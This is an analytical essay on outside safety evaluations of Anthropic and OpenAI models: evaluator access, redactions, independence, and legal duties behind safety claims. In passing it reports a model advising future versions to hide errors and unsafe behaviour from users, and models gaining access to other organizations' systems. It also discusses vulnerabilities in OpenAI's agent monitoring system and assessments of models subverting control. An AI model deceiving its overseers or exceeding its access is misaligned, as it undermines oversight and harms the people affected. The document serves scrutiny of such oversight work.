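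The approval rule is also strictest for the evaluators who see the least. If Anthropic mainly feared leaks, third-level evaluators would need the closest control, because they learn the most secrets. The rule makes more sense if Anthropic worries that inexperienced evaluators will misunderstand the evidence. In that case, a right to comment before publication or to publish a reply could let Anthropic correct mistakes without the power to block a report.

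### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI's agreements focus on particular questions. Apollo will assess four claims about whether models try to subvert the people or systems meant to control them. This is close to the design Apollo proposed in September. Apollo will receive relevant code, training data and records of reinforcement learning runs, and will be able to question copies of models saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

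Apollo may still find things that embarrass OpenAI. OpenAI had already published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. Apollo has six people working for four months, far more time than METR and Redwood had for the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

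Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo cannot confirm this from the logs, it needs OpenAI's attestation to publish it. OpenAI can refuse, but Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

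An evaluator that can report a developer's refusals can at least tell readers that something is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Readers who learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something may still not learn what it was or how serious it was.

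The rule may also have a legal purpose. California could probably use a formal attestation in court as easily as OpenAI's own publications, so OpenAI's lawyers would want to review it carefully. There is no direct evidence that they asked for the rule. California sued on the day the agreements were announced, but negotiations had begun weeks earlier, so the lawsuit itself cannot explain the program.

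METR evaluates both companies, which makes its access at each a useful comparison. At Anthropic, its team has broad access to internal systems. At OpenAI, its first assessment covers misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR can set its own priorities only within that run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI had reached only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. METR had already worked with both companies, so familiarity does not easily explain the difference. OpenAI's greater legal exposure may help explain it. The difference may shrink if OpenAI expands the program, as it says it will.

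thezvi welcomed the agreements, partly because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord is a much easier standard for OpenAI to meet, because it required independent assessments without promising evaluators the access of an employee.

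OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both this and the criticism can be true, since an assessor can see one project in great detail and still know little about the rest of the company.

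### Employees who talk to evaluators

OpenAI's program differs most clearly from an employee's access in its rules on conversations. OpenAI approves the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be told before they have a substantive conversation. An employee therefore cannot count on confidentiality when raising a concern about a manager.

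Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. Those messages would let evaluators see how staff discuss problems, including ones nobody thought to mention in an interview. They also contain personal remarks and unrelated business, so OpenAI has a legitimate reason to restrict access. Letting evaluators search only selected safety channels could reduce that problem.

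Doubts about OpenAI's commitment had grown after it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to admit embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

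Boise State Public Radio did not report why OpenAI dismissed the three. In a statement to the broadcaster, OpenAI defended the evaluation program, saying that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees and that it had a process for providing statements about things they learned informally. The sequence of events does not show that OpenAI dismissed anyone for helping evaluators, but the dismissal of a colleague who dealt closely with outside investigators could make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason. The requirement to inform OpenAI about some conversations would add to that caution. The evaluators asked in their letter for protection from retaliation, and METR's proposal for private interviews would help employees who fear it.

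### Accenture and the problem of other business

Anthropic's choice of Accenture raised a different concern about independence. The companies announced their partnership on September 18, the same day researchers published their letter, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work important and urgent, but says that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

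Accenture, Faculty's parent company, also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so if Faculty found a serious weakness in an Anthropic model, that model could become harder for Accenture to sell. The letter's signatories objected to this kind of tie when they wrote that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Payment that depended on a favorable result would be a more direct conflict, but there is no report that Accenture's agreement includes such a condition.

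Anthropic presented Accenture's experience with business customers as an advantage, because Accenture's staff know how companies use AI. That knowledge could help Faculty find problems a research nonprofit would miss. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic and Accenture could make Faculty's reports easier to trust by disclosing how much their other business with each other is worth and whether the people who run it can influence the evaluation. Accenture also plans to work with other AI developers, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic but gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the whole industry.

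David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but developers have given it access to models and free tokens (the units in which they charge for model use), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

Access can influence an evaluator even when money does not. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly," that they give something up for their privileged access. After feedback from OpenAI, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redacted nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But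 they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

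## The first inside reviews: what was found and what was withheld

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Two weeks earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published a short account of a review at OpenAI and kept the details in a confidential report. Both reviews began before the September pledges, so neither ran under the terms the companies later agreed on for embedded evaluators.

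### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities could appear sooner than governments or even the developers expect. Outsiders find the pace hard to measure because most of the research happens inside a few companies. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As usual, METR accepted free tokens but no payment. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

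thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what the team could see. It included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code changes and forecasts for a future model. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring the speedup met with the team frequently. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, but some sensitive topics were off limits, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide relevant information. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out. It therefore depended heavily on figures that Anthropic had produced.

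The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

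Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about progress on work where success is harder to define.

The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. According to thezvi, someone looking only at the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos.

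METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the effects of each cause add together, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI, far more than the doubling METR found. Both figures can be right, because a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But people are also poor judges of their own productivity, and METR says the staff's answers are hard to interpret.

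METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic redacted and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table below groups the main items by the question they help answer.

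| Question | What METR published | What readers cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | Growth on the benchmark index, with its uncertainty | Key intermediate measures and more detailed estimates |
| What is causing the speedup? | Its judgment about AI's share; a summary of interviews and surveys | Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning gains from better methods |
| Will it continue? | Its judgment that it saw no significant bottleneck | Details of the bottlenecks; forecasts for future models |
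| What did METR examine? | A summary of the kinds of data | The detailed description |

The published evidence is most useful on the question of speed, where the benchmark estimate of 1.9 is close to METR's overall judgment of about 2. Readers can therefore see at least one way to reach that judgment. They have much less evidence about the causes and the future, which matter more to a government deciding how urgently to act.

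Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, explained the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

The commercial reason is easy to believe, because METR was studying what makes Anthropic's research faster, and few facts about the company would be worth more to a competitor. Those facts were also the best evidence for METR's conclusions, so Anthropic could not protect them without hiding that evidence from readers.

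The safety reason is plausible too. If other developers copied Anthropic's methods, more companies would advance at the faster pace, perhaps with weaker safeguards. But outsiders cannot easily test whether this was a real motive. Almost anything that helps a competitor commercially also helps it go faster, so a company that cared only about profit could redact the same passages and give the same explanation.

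The argument is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A description of a training method could save a competitor months of work. A single figure for overall algorithmic progress gives it much less to copy, although a breakdown might show it where to invest. Anthropic let METR publish the headline result, even though it may encourage rivals to race by showing them how much faster they could go.

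Secrecy is also a safety risk, because governments may hesitate to act on evidence they cannot examine, and they have less time to prepare if AI progress really is accelerating. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but he still thought Anthropic had made the right decision. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

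### The review at OpenAI

The pilot at OpenAI ran from July 21 to August 11 and was much smaller. METR and Redwood sent one researcher each to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to CNA, they had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. They assessed the system as it was on and before July 21, the day OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked.

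The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

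OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details private. Companies routinely repair security weaknesses before anyone publishes them, because a description could help an attacker. Here it might also help an AI agent that could read it. This reason becomes weaker once the company has made the repairs, but Anthropic's research methods could remain valuable until its competitors discover them independently.

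The rule against disclosing redactions is harder to justify. Disclosing that OpenAI had removed important information would rarely help an attacker, but it would help readers judge how much to rely on the summary. The pilot was partly a trial of what deep access for outsiders could look like, and OpenAI learned about weaknesses that it could then repair. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* explains that the pilot was not meant to give the public a full view of the monitoring system.

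OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Readers can therefore be fairly sure that outsiders found weaknesses and that OpenAI knows about them, but they have only OpenAI's word that it fixed them. Having the evaluators test the repairs could have settled whether they worked, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

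### What a reader can conclude without the evidence

A published conclusion is still evidence when its basis is secret, but its strength depends on how often the evaluator would reach that conclusion by mistake. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 90 percent of the time if it had happened and 30 percent of the time if it hadn't. After reading METR's report of a doubling, the reader should put the chance at 75 percent.

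Now suppose METR can publish all its evidence, and outside critics catch two-thirds of mistaken reports. The rate of mistaken reports falls from 30 to 10 percent, and a report that survives criticism should raise the reader's estimate to 90 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why redaction weakens a review even if the evaluator is honest and nobody has altered its conclusion.

What evaluators may say about the redactions also matters, as their three recent reports on OpenAI and Anthropic show. The statement about the Hugging Face investigation appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

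| Review | What the evaluators could say about redactions | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack, August | Except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions | Readers know where important evidence is missing |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October | They could not independently disclose redactions | The lack of a warning does not mean the summary is complete |
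| Anthropic's pace, November | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence | The conclusions depend heavily on METR's judgment |

Withheld evidence does not necessarily support the published conclusion. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the withheld evidence makes an even stronger case for acceleration. METR itself is more cautious, saying that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to combine it.

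*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of relying on evaluators' private judgment. Cotra, who works at METR but was not writing on its behalf, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. An accountant can keep a client's records private and still give a useful opinion because readers know roughly what rules the accountant applied, but evaluators of frontier AI have no comparable rules. Keeping their evidence private also prevents other researchers from using it to develop better methods.

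METR's willingness to publish criticism gives readers some reason to trust it when it agrees with a company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. But METR has also admitted that its need for good relations with developers affects its decisions. It said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

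METR could show the public more of its evidence when it compared two versions of a report by Anthropic. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded 2x. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

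In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR was verifying a specific claim, and readers can judge the result by comparing Anthropic's account with METR's, without learning how Anthropic trains its models.

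### A conclusion published before a stock-market listing

Anthropic let METR publish these findings the same month it planned to sell shares to the public. They were awkward because Amodei had called for slower development less than two months earlier, while his own company was speeding up, and because METR had now said that Anthropic's public account was too low. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and could have tried to remove the benchmark estimate, but it chose not to. This is evidence that it will accept some embarrassment in return for a credible outside review.

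However, investors may have welcomed the main finding. A company whose models improve twice as fast as before looks like a stronger competitor, even if that pace alarms people who worry about safety. The finding also supported Amodei's argument that the industry needs to slow down. Anthropic therefore had commercial and political reasons to publish it, so its decision to do so is weak evidence that it would allow publication of a finding that damaged both its safety reputation and its share price.

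METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it, but gives no reason. The figures are commercially sensitive, so the decision does not prove that they were embarrassing. But a small share for safety could have damaged Anthropic's public image in a way that faster progress did not. A developer can avoid an unwelcome conclusion by narrowing what an evaluator studies, without having to redact anything.

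### Partial remedies

A developer loses little when a reviewer states what was withheld. METR's table lists the kinds of evidence Anthropic withheld, and METR's freedom to publish it is a clear improvement on the OpenAI pilot. METR could make such statements more useful by giving two estimates, one based only on the published evidence and one based on everything it saw. Readers could tell from a large gap that the withheld evidence had changed METR's view, and in which direction. The developer might object that the gap itself reveals something about that evidence, and METR says some redactions are hard to describe without disclosing what they protect.

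Evaluators can describe redactions more accurately if they see both the redacted and unredacted versions. Anthropic had already shared both versions of a draft risk report with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But evaluators who see withheld evidence may still not judge whether the company should have withheld it. In its review of the February report, METR said it had not examined whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate.

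A second evaluator could examine the same evidence and reach a conclusion before seeing METR's. In the earlier example, if the two evaluators made mistakes independently and at the same rates, and both reported a doubling, the reader's estimate would rise from 75 to 90 percent. METR would gain as much by publishing everything. If the second evaluator made exactly the same mistakes as METR, its agreement would add nothing.

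Real evaluators would fall somewhere between these extremes. They would probably use the same figures from Anthropic, and few people have the right expertise. For example, Redwood's researcher on the Hugging Face investigation was also under contract for METR. Each additional evaluator increases the risk of a leak, which gives the developer a reason to refuse.

A developer could also give the full report to a regulator in confidence. Neither of Anthropic's reasons for redacting is a strong argument against this if the regulator can keep secrets, because a government office does not sell AI models or need a roadmap for building them. Officials could compare reports from several developers and act on a danger they could not describe in public. thezvi wants Congress to go further and subpoena Anthropic for the complete report and whatever else the company knows.

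The regulator would need staff who can understand the evidence, and the public would have to trust both that staff and the evaluator. Developers may also become less open if a report written for a regulator can later reach a prosecutor. After California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a company's lawyers would probably want to know who else could read such a report before letting an evaluator write it.

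## Claims made to customers and investors

Most people who buy an AI product or a developer's shares never read an evaluator's report. They rely on what the developer says in advertisements, on its website and in its stock-market filings. US law penalizes false statements in all of these places, and it can penalize a seller for a claim even if nobody has proved the claim false.

### The duty to have evidence first

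The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law in the United States. Since a 1972 decision about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, it has held that a seller needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A seller that tests a claim only after advertising it has broken the rule, even if the tests support the claim. In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC said that the amount of evidence a seller needs depends on the product and the claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A seller that advertises a particular kind of proof, such as a clinical trial, must have it.

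The FTC can enforce this rule without finding out how good a product is. In Dye's model, outsiders can't tell a firm with no test results from one with bad results. Under the evidence rule, neither firm may make a claim it lacks evidence for, but both may stay silent, because the rule covers only what a seller chooses to tell people. A developer that says nothing about how it contains its agents does not need evidence that it contains them, unless its silence makes something else it said misleading. The rule also doesn't cover boasts so general that no reasonable buyer would take them as fact.

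### A detector that was 98 percent accurate

Workado, a small company, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI model had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed the tool was over 98 percent accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. It also said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the model to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing on general-purpose text had found an accuracy of 53 percent, slightly above the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

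The FTC charged that Workado's claim was false, misleading or unsupported when the company made it. Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. The FTC says Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

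The order did not fine Workado. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, though breaking an order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. An unsupported claim may therefore cost a company little until the FTC notices it. The order also does not require the evidence to come from an outsider, so Workado can rely on its own tests if they are good enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) advises companies that the standard for AI performance claims is still developing but will probably require information about how they trained and tested the model. An outside evaluator would ask for much the same information.

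A frontier developer could easily make Workado's alleged mistake. It might test its safeguards only on requests in English and then advertise how many dangerous requests they block. Even if that figure was accurate for the test, it might be badly wrong for customers who write in other languages.

The FTC has also applied the rule to claims about fairness and physical safety. In 2024 it acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised facial recognition free of racial and gender bias, and Evolv, which had sold schools AI scanners for detecting weapons. The Evolv settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. A company with large business customers has more to lose from cancelled contracts than from an order to send emails.

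### The inquiry into frontier developers

The FTC opened its inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News that the inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC can pursue some serious harms to consumers as unfair even if the company never made a false claim.

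On October 1, the FTC had still not said whether it had found any violation, as Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Later that month, it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies, and that it plans to seek testimony from top executives. Investigators could use the documents to compare what each company told the public with what it knew at the time.

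The FTC also planned to ask METR for information, according to a CBS report cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The agency may then see what developers redacted from METR's public reports. It is unclear how aggressively the FTC will investigate. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more interested in American leadership of the industry than in regulation.

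### How Florida uses OpenAI's own words

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, for deceptive and unfair trade practices and for creating a public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) devotes a chapter to how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as trustworthy, reliable and safe. Some of the statements it quotes would be much easier to check than others. The last row of the table below is about a research pledge from 2023.

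| What OpenAI or Altman told the public | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's agent beats people "by a significant margin" on realistic data-science tasks | The tasks, the scores, and details of the people it was compared with |
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | A definition of "safe," then many test conversations |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Perhaps nothing would do; a court might treat it as a boast |
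| Safety is "core to our mission" | Nothing would settle it |
| OpenAI will devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research | Internal records of who used the computers, and for what |

Florida argues that ChatGPT is unreliable, citing an international study in which about 45 percent of chatbots' answers about the news had problems. The study covered several companies' products and only questions about current events, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT's reliability in data science. It better supports Florida's separate point that OpenAI's advertisements did not warn people that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

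Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features went into production. A chief executive who might have to pay with his own money has a stronger reason to ask for evidence before he repeats a claim.

The suit also concerns a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received close to that amount.

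The number in OpenAI's pledge can mean very different amounts of computing power. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units a year in 2023. The pledge could mean 20 units every year, or 20 units in total over four years, which is 5 a year. If OpenAI's supply then grew to 1,000 units a year, the team's share would be 2 percent on the first reading and 0.5 percent on the second. OpenAI would also have to decide whether work that makes a product both safer and easier to sell counts as safety research.

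Nobody outside OpenAI could have determined in 2023 whether it was keeping its pledge. In a lawsuit, Florida can demand the records, but breaking a promise is not automatically deception. The state would have a stronger case if OpenAI never meant to keep the pledge, or let people keep believing it was doing so when it wasn't. Florida would also have to connect the pledge to consumers, and probably few of them chose a chatbot because of a research budget. An auditor who checked the allocation every year could have given OpenAI a defense, or warned it early that it needed to correct its statements.

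### What a company owes its investors

A company that sells shares to the US public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part, the prospectus, describes the business and its risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses if the statement contained an important falsehood or left out a fact that made it misleading. They do not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them, and the company is liable even if it can show that it was careful.

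Anthropic priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). If investors learned of a false claim and the shares fell to $63, the damages on those shares could reach $19.6 billion. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

Directors and the banks that sell the shares have a defense if they investigated reasonably. They can do less checking on any part of the filing that a named expert takes responsibility for, as auditors do for the accounts. An AI evaluator could in theory play the same role for safety claims. But it would then be liable for its mistakes, and an evaluator the size of METR could not cover losses on this scale.

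Companies have more freedom when they give opinions than when they state facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, a developer could mislead investors by writing that it believes its safeguards are adequate without disclosing that an outside evaluator told it the opposite. A developer that wants to state its opinion freely therefore has another reason not to request an outside evaluation.

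The SEC's cases about exaggerated AI claims have involved facts that anyone with access to the companies' operations could have checked, which makes them much easier to take to court than the question of whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had told investors its drive-through system removed the need for people to take orders, although most orders still required human help. That April it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed nearly all purchases when contractors were doing the work.

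### What the listing documents contain

Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to the Associated Press story *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, carried by Boston 25 News. Anthropic warns that its models could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models." It makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that they will be correct, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after customers are using it.

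Anthropic tells investors that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" in reducing catastrophic risks, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). This warning is franker than most advertising, but it also protects Anthropic in court. Developers with excellent safeguards and developers with poor ones could both truthfully publish it, so it does not help investors tell them apart.

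A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Federal appeals judges in California have let shareholders sue Alphabet and Facebook on that theory. Anthropic tells investors that its models could gain access to other organizations' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some of its models had already done so, but Anthropic had announced this in July, so investors would find it harder to argue that they did not know.

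In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as accepting embedded evaluators but ruling out any slowdown that the rest of the industry does not join. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his account, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if that fails. An investor who believes this has a reason to worry about any check that delays a release.

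Shareholders will have little power to demand more checks. The founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, so outside investors cannot outvote management on those matters, though they can sell their shares or sue.

Securities rules can also make a company say less. Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about its prospectus, citing the quiet period, when federal rules restrict what a company may say around a share sale. The rules did not stop the company from publicly defending its redactions to METR's report the following week.

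OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare. It filed a draft confidentially in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and does not plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. It must publish the prospectus before it begins marketing its shares. Its lawyers therefore have time to bring its safety claims into line with its records, by gathering better evidence or softening the claims.

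### Proof or vaguer words

A simple example shows which of the two a developer would choose. Suppose a precise safety claim would bring in $10 million of sales but has a 20 percent chance of being false. A check costs $3 million and shows whether the claim is true. The developer can also make a vague claim, which carries no legal risk but sells less. The table gives the expected profit in millions of dollars.

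| What the developer does | Damages of 10; vague claim earns 4 | Damages of 100; vague claim earns 4 | Damages of 100; vague claim earns 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the precise claim without checking | 8 | −10 | −10 |
| Checks, then makes the precise claim if it is true and the vague one if not | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Makes the vague claim without checking | 4 | 4 | 8 |

When damages for false claims are low, a developer risks making specific claims without an outside check. When damages are higher, it stops doing so. It then pays for the check if vague claims sell poorly, but if they sell almost as well as proven ones, it makes vague claims instead and buyers learn less than before.

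The enforcement record gives developers some reason to be vague. The case against Workado concerned a specific percentage it had claimed, and the SEC's cases concerned plain facts about what a product did. Florida is testing whether broader assurances are punishable too, and a win would make vague language less safe. There is less evidence that enforcement leads developers to accept outside checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let in outside evaluators, but neither cited advertising or securities law as a reason. Investors bought Anthropic's shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, after reading many pages of warnings and no promise that its safeguards would work.

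### What business customers ask for

Business customers can insist on proof more easily than consumers can, and they are increasingly important to developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most of the company's revenue now comes from businesses, according to ПРАЙМ's *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году* (2026), a Russian report relaying Reuters. Dario Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an interest in saying so, and customers who want a controllable model may not ask an outsider to confirm that it is one.

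Customers' demand for outside checks is easier to see in data security. Large companies routinely ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how the supplier protects customers' data. OpenAI and Anthropic both obtain these reports, and Anthropic also has an outside certificate for its management of AI risks. So developers pay for checks that help them win contracts, but a SOC 2 report mainly concerns the customer's own data, not harm to other people.

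Some customers also want safeguards to interrupt them less. In early September, before its listing, Anthropic advertised that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interruptions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was warning its customers that new safeguards might stop legitimate work.

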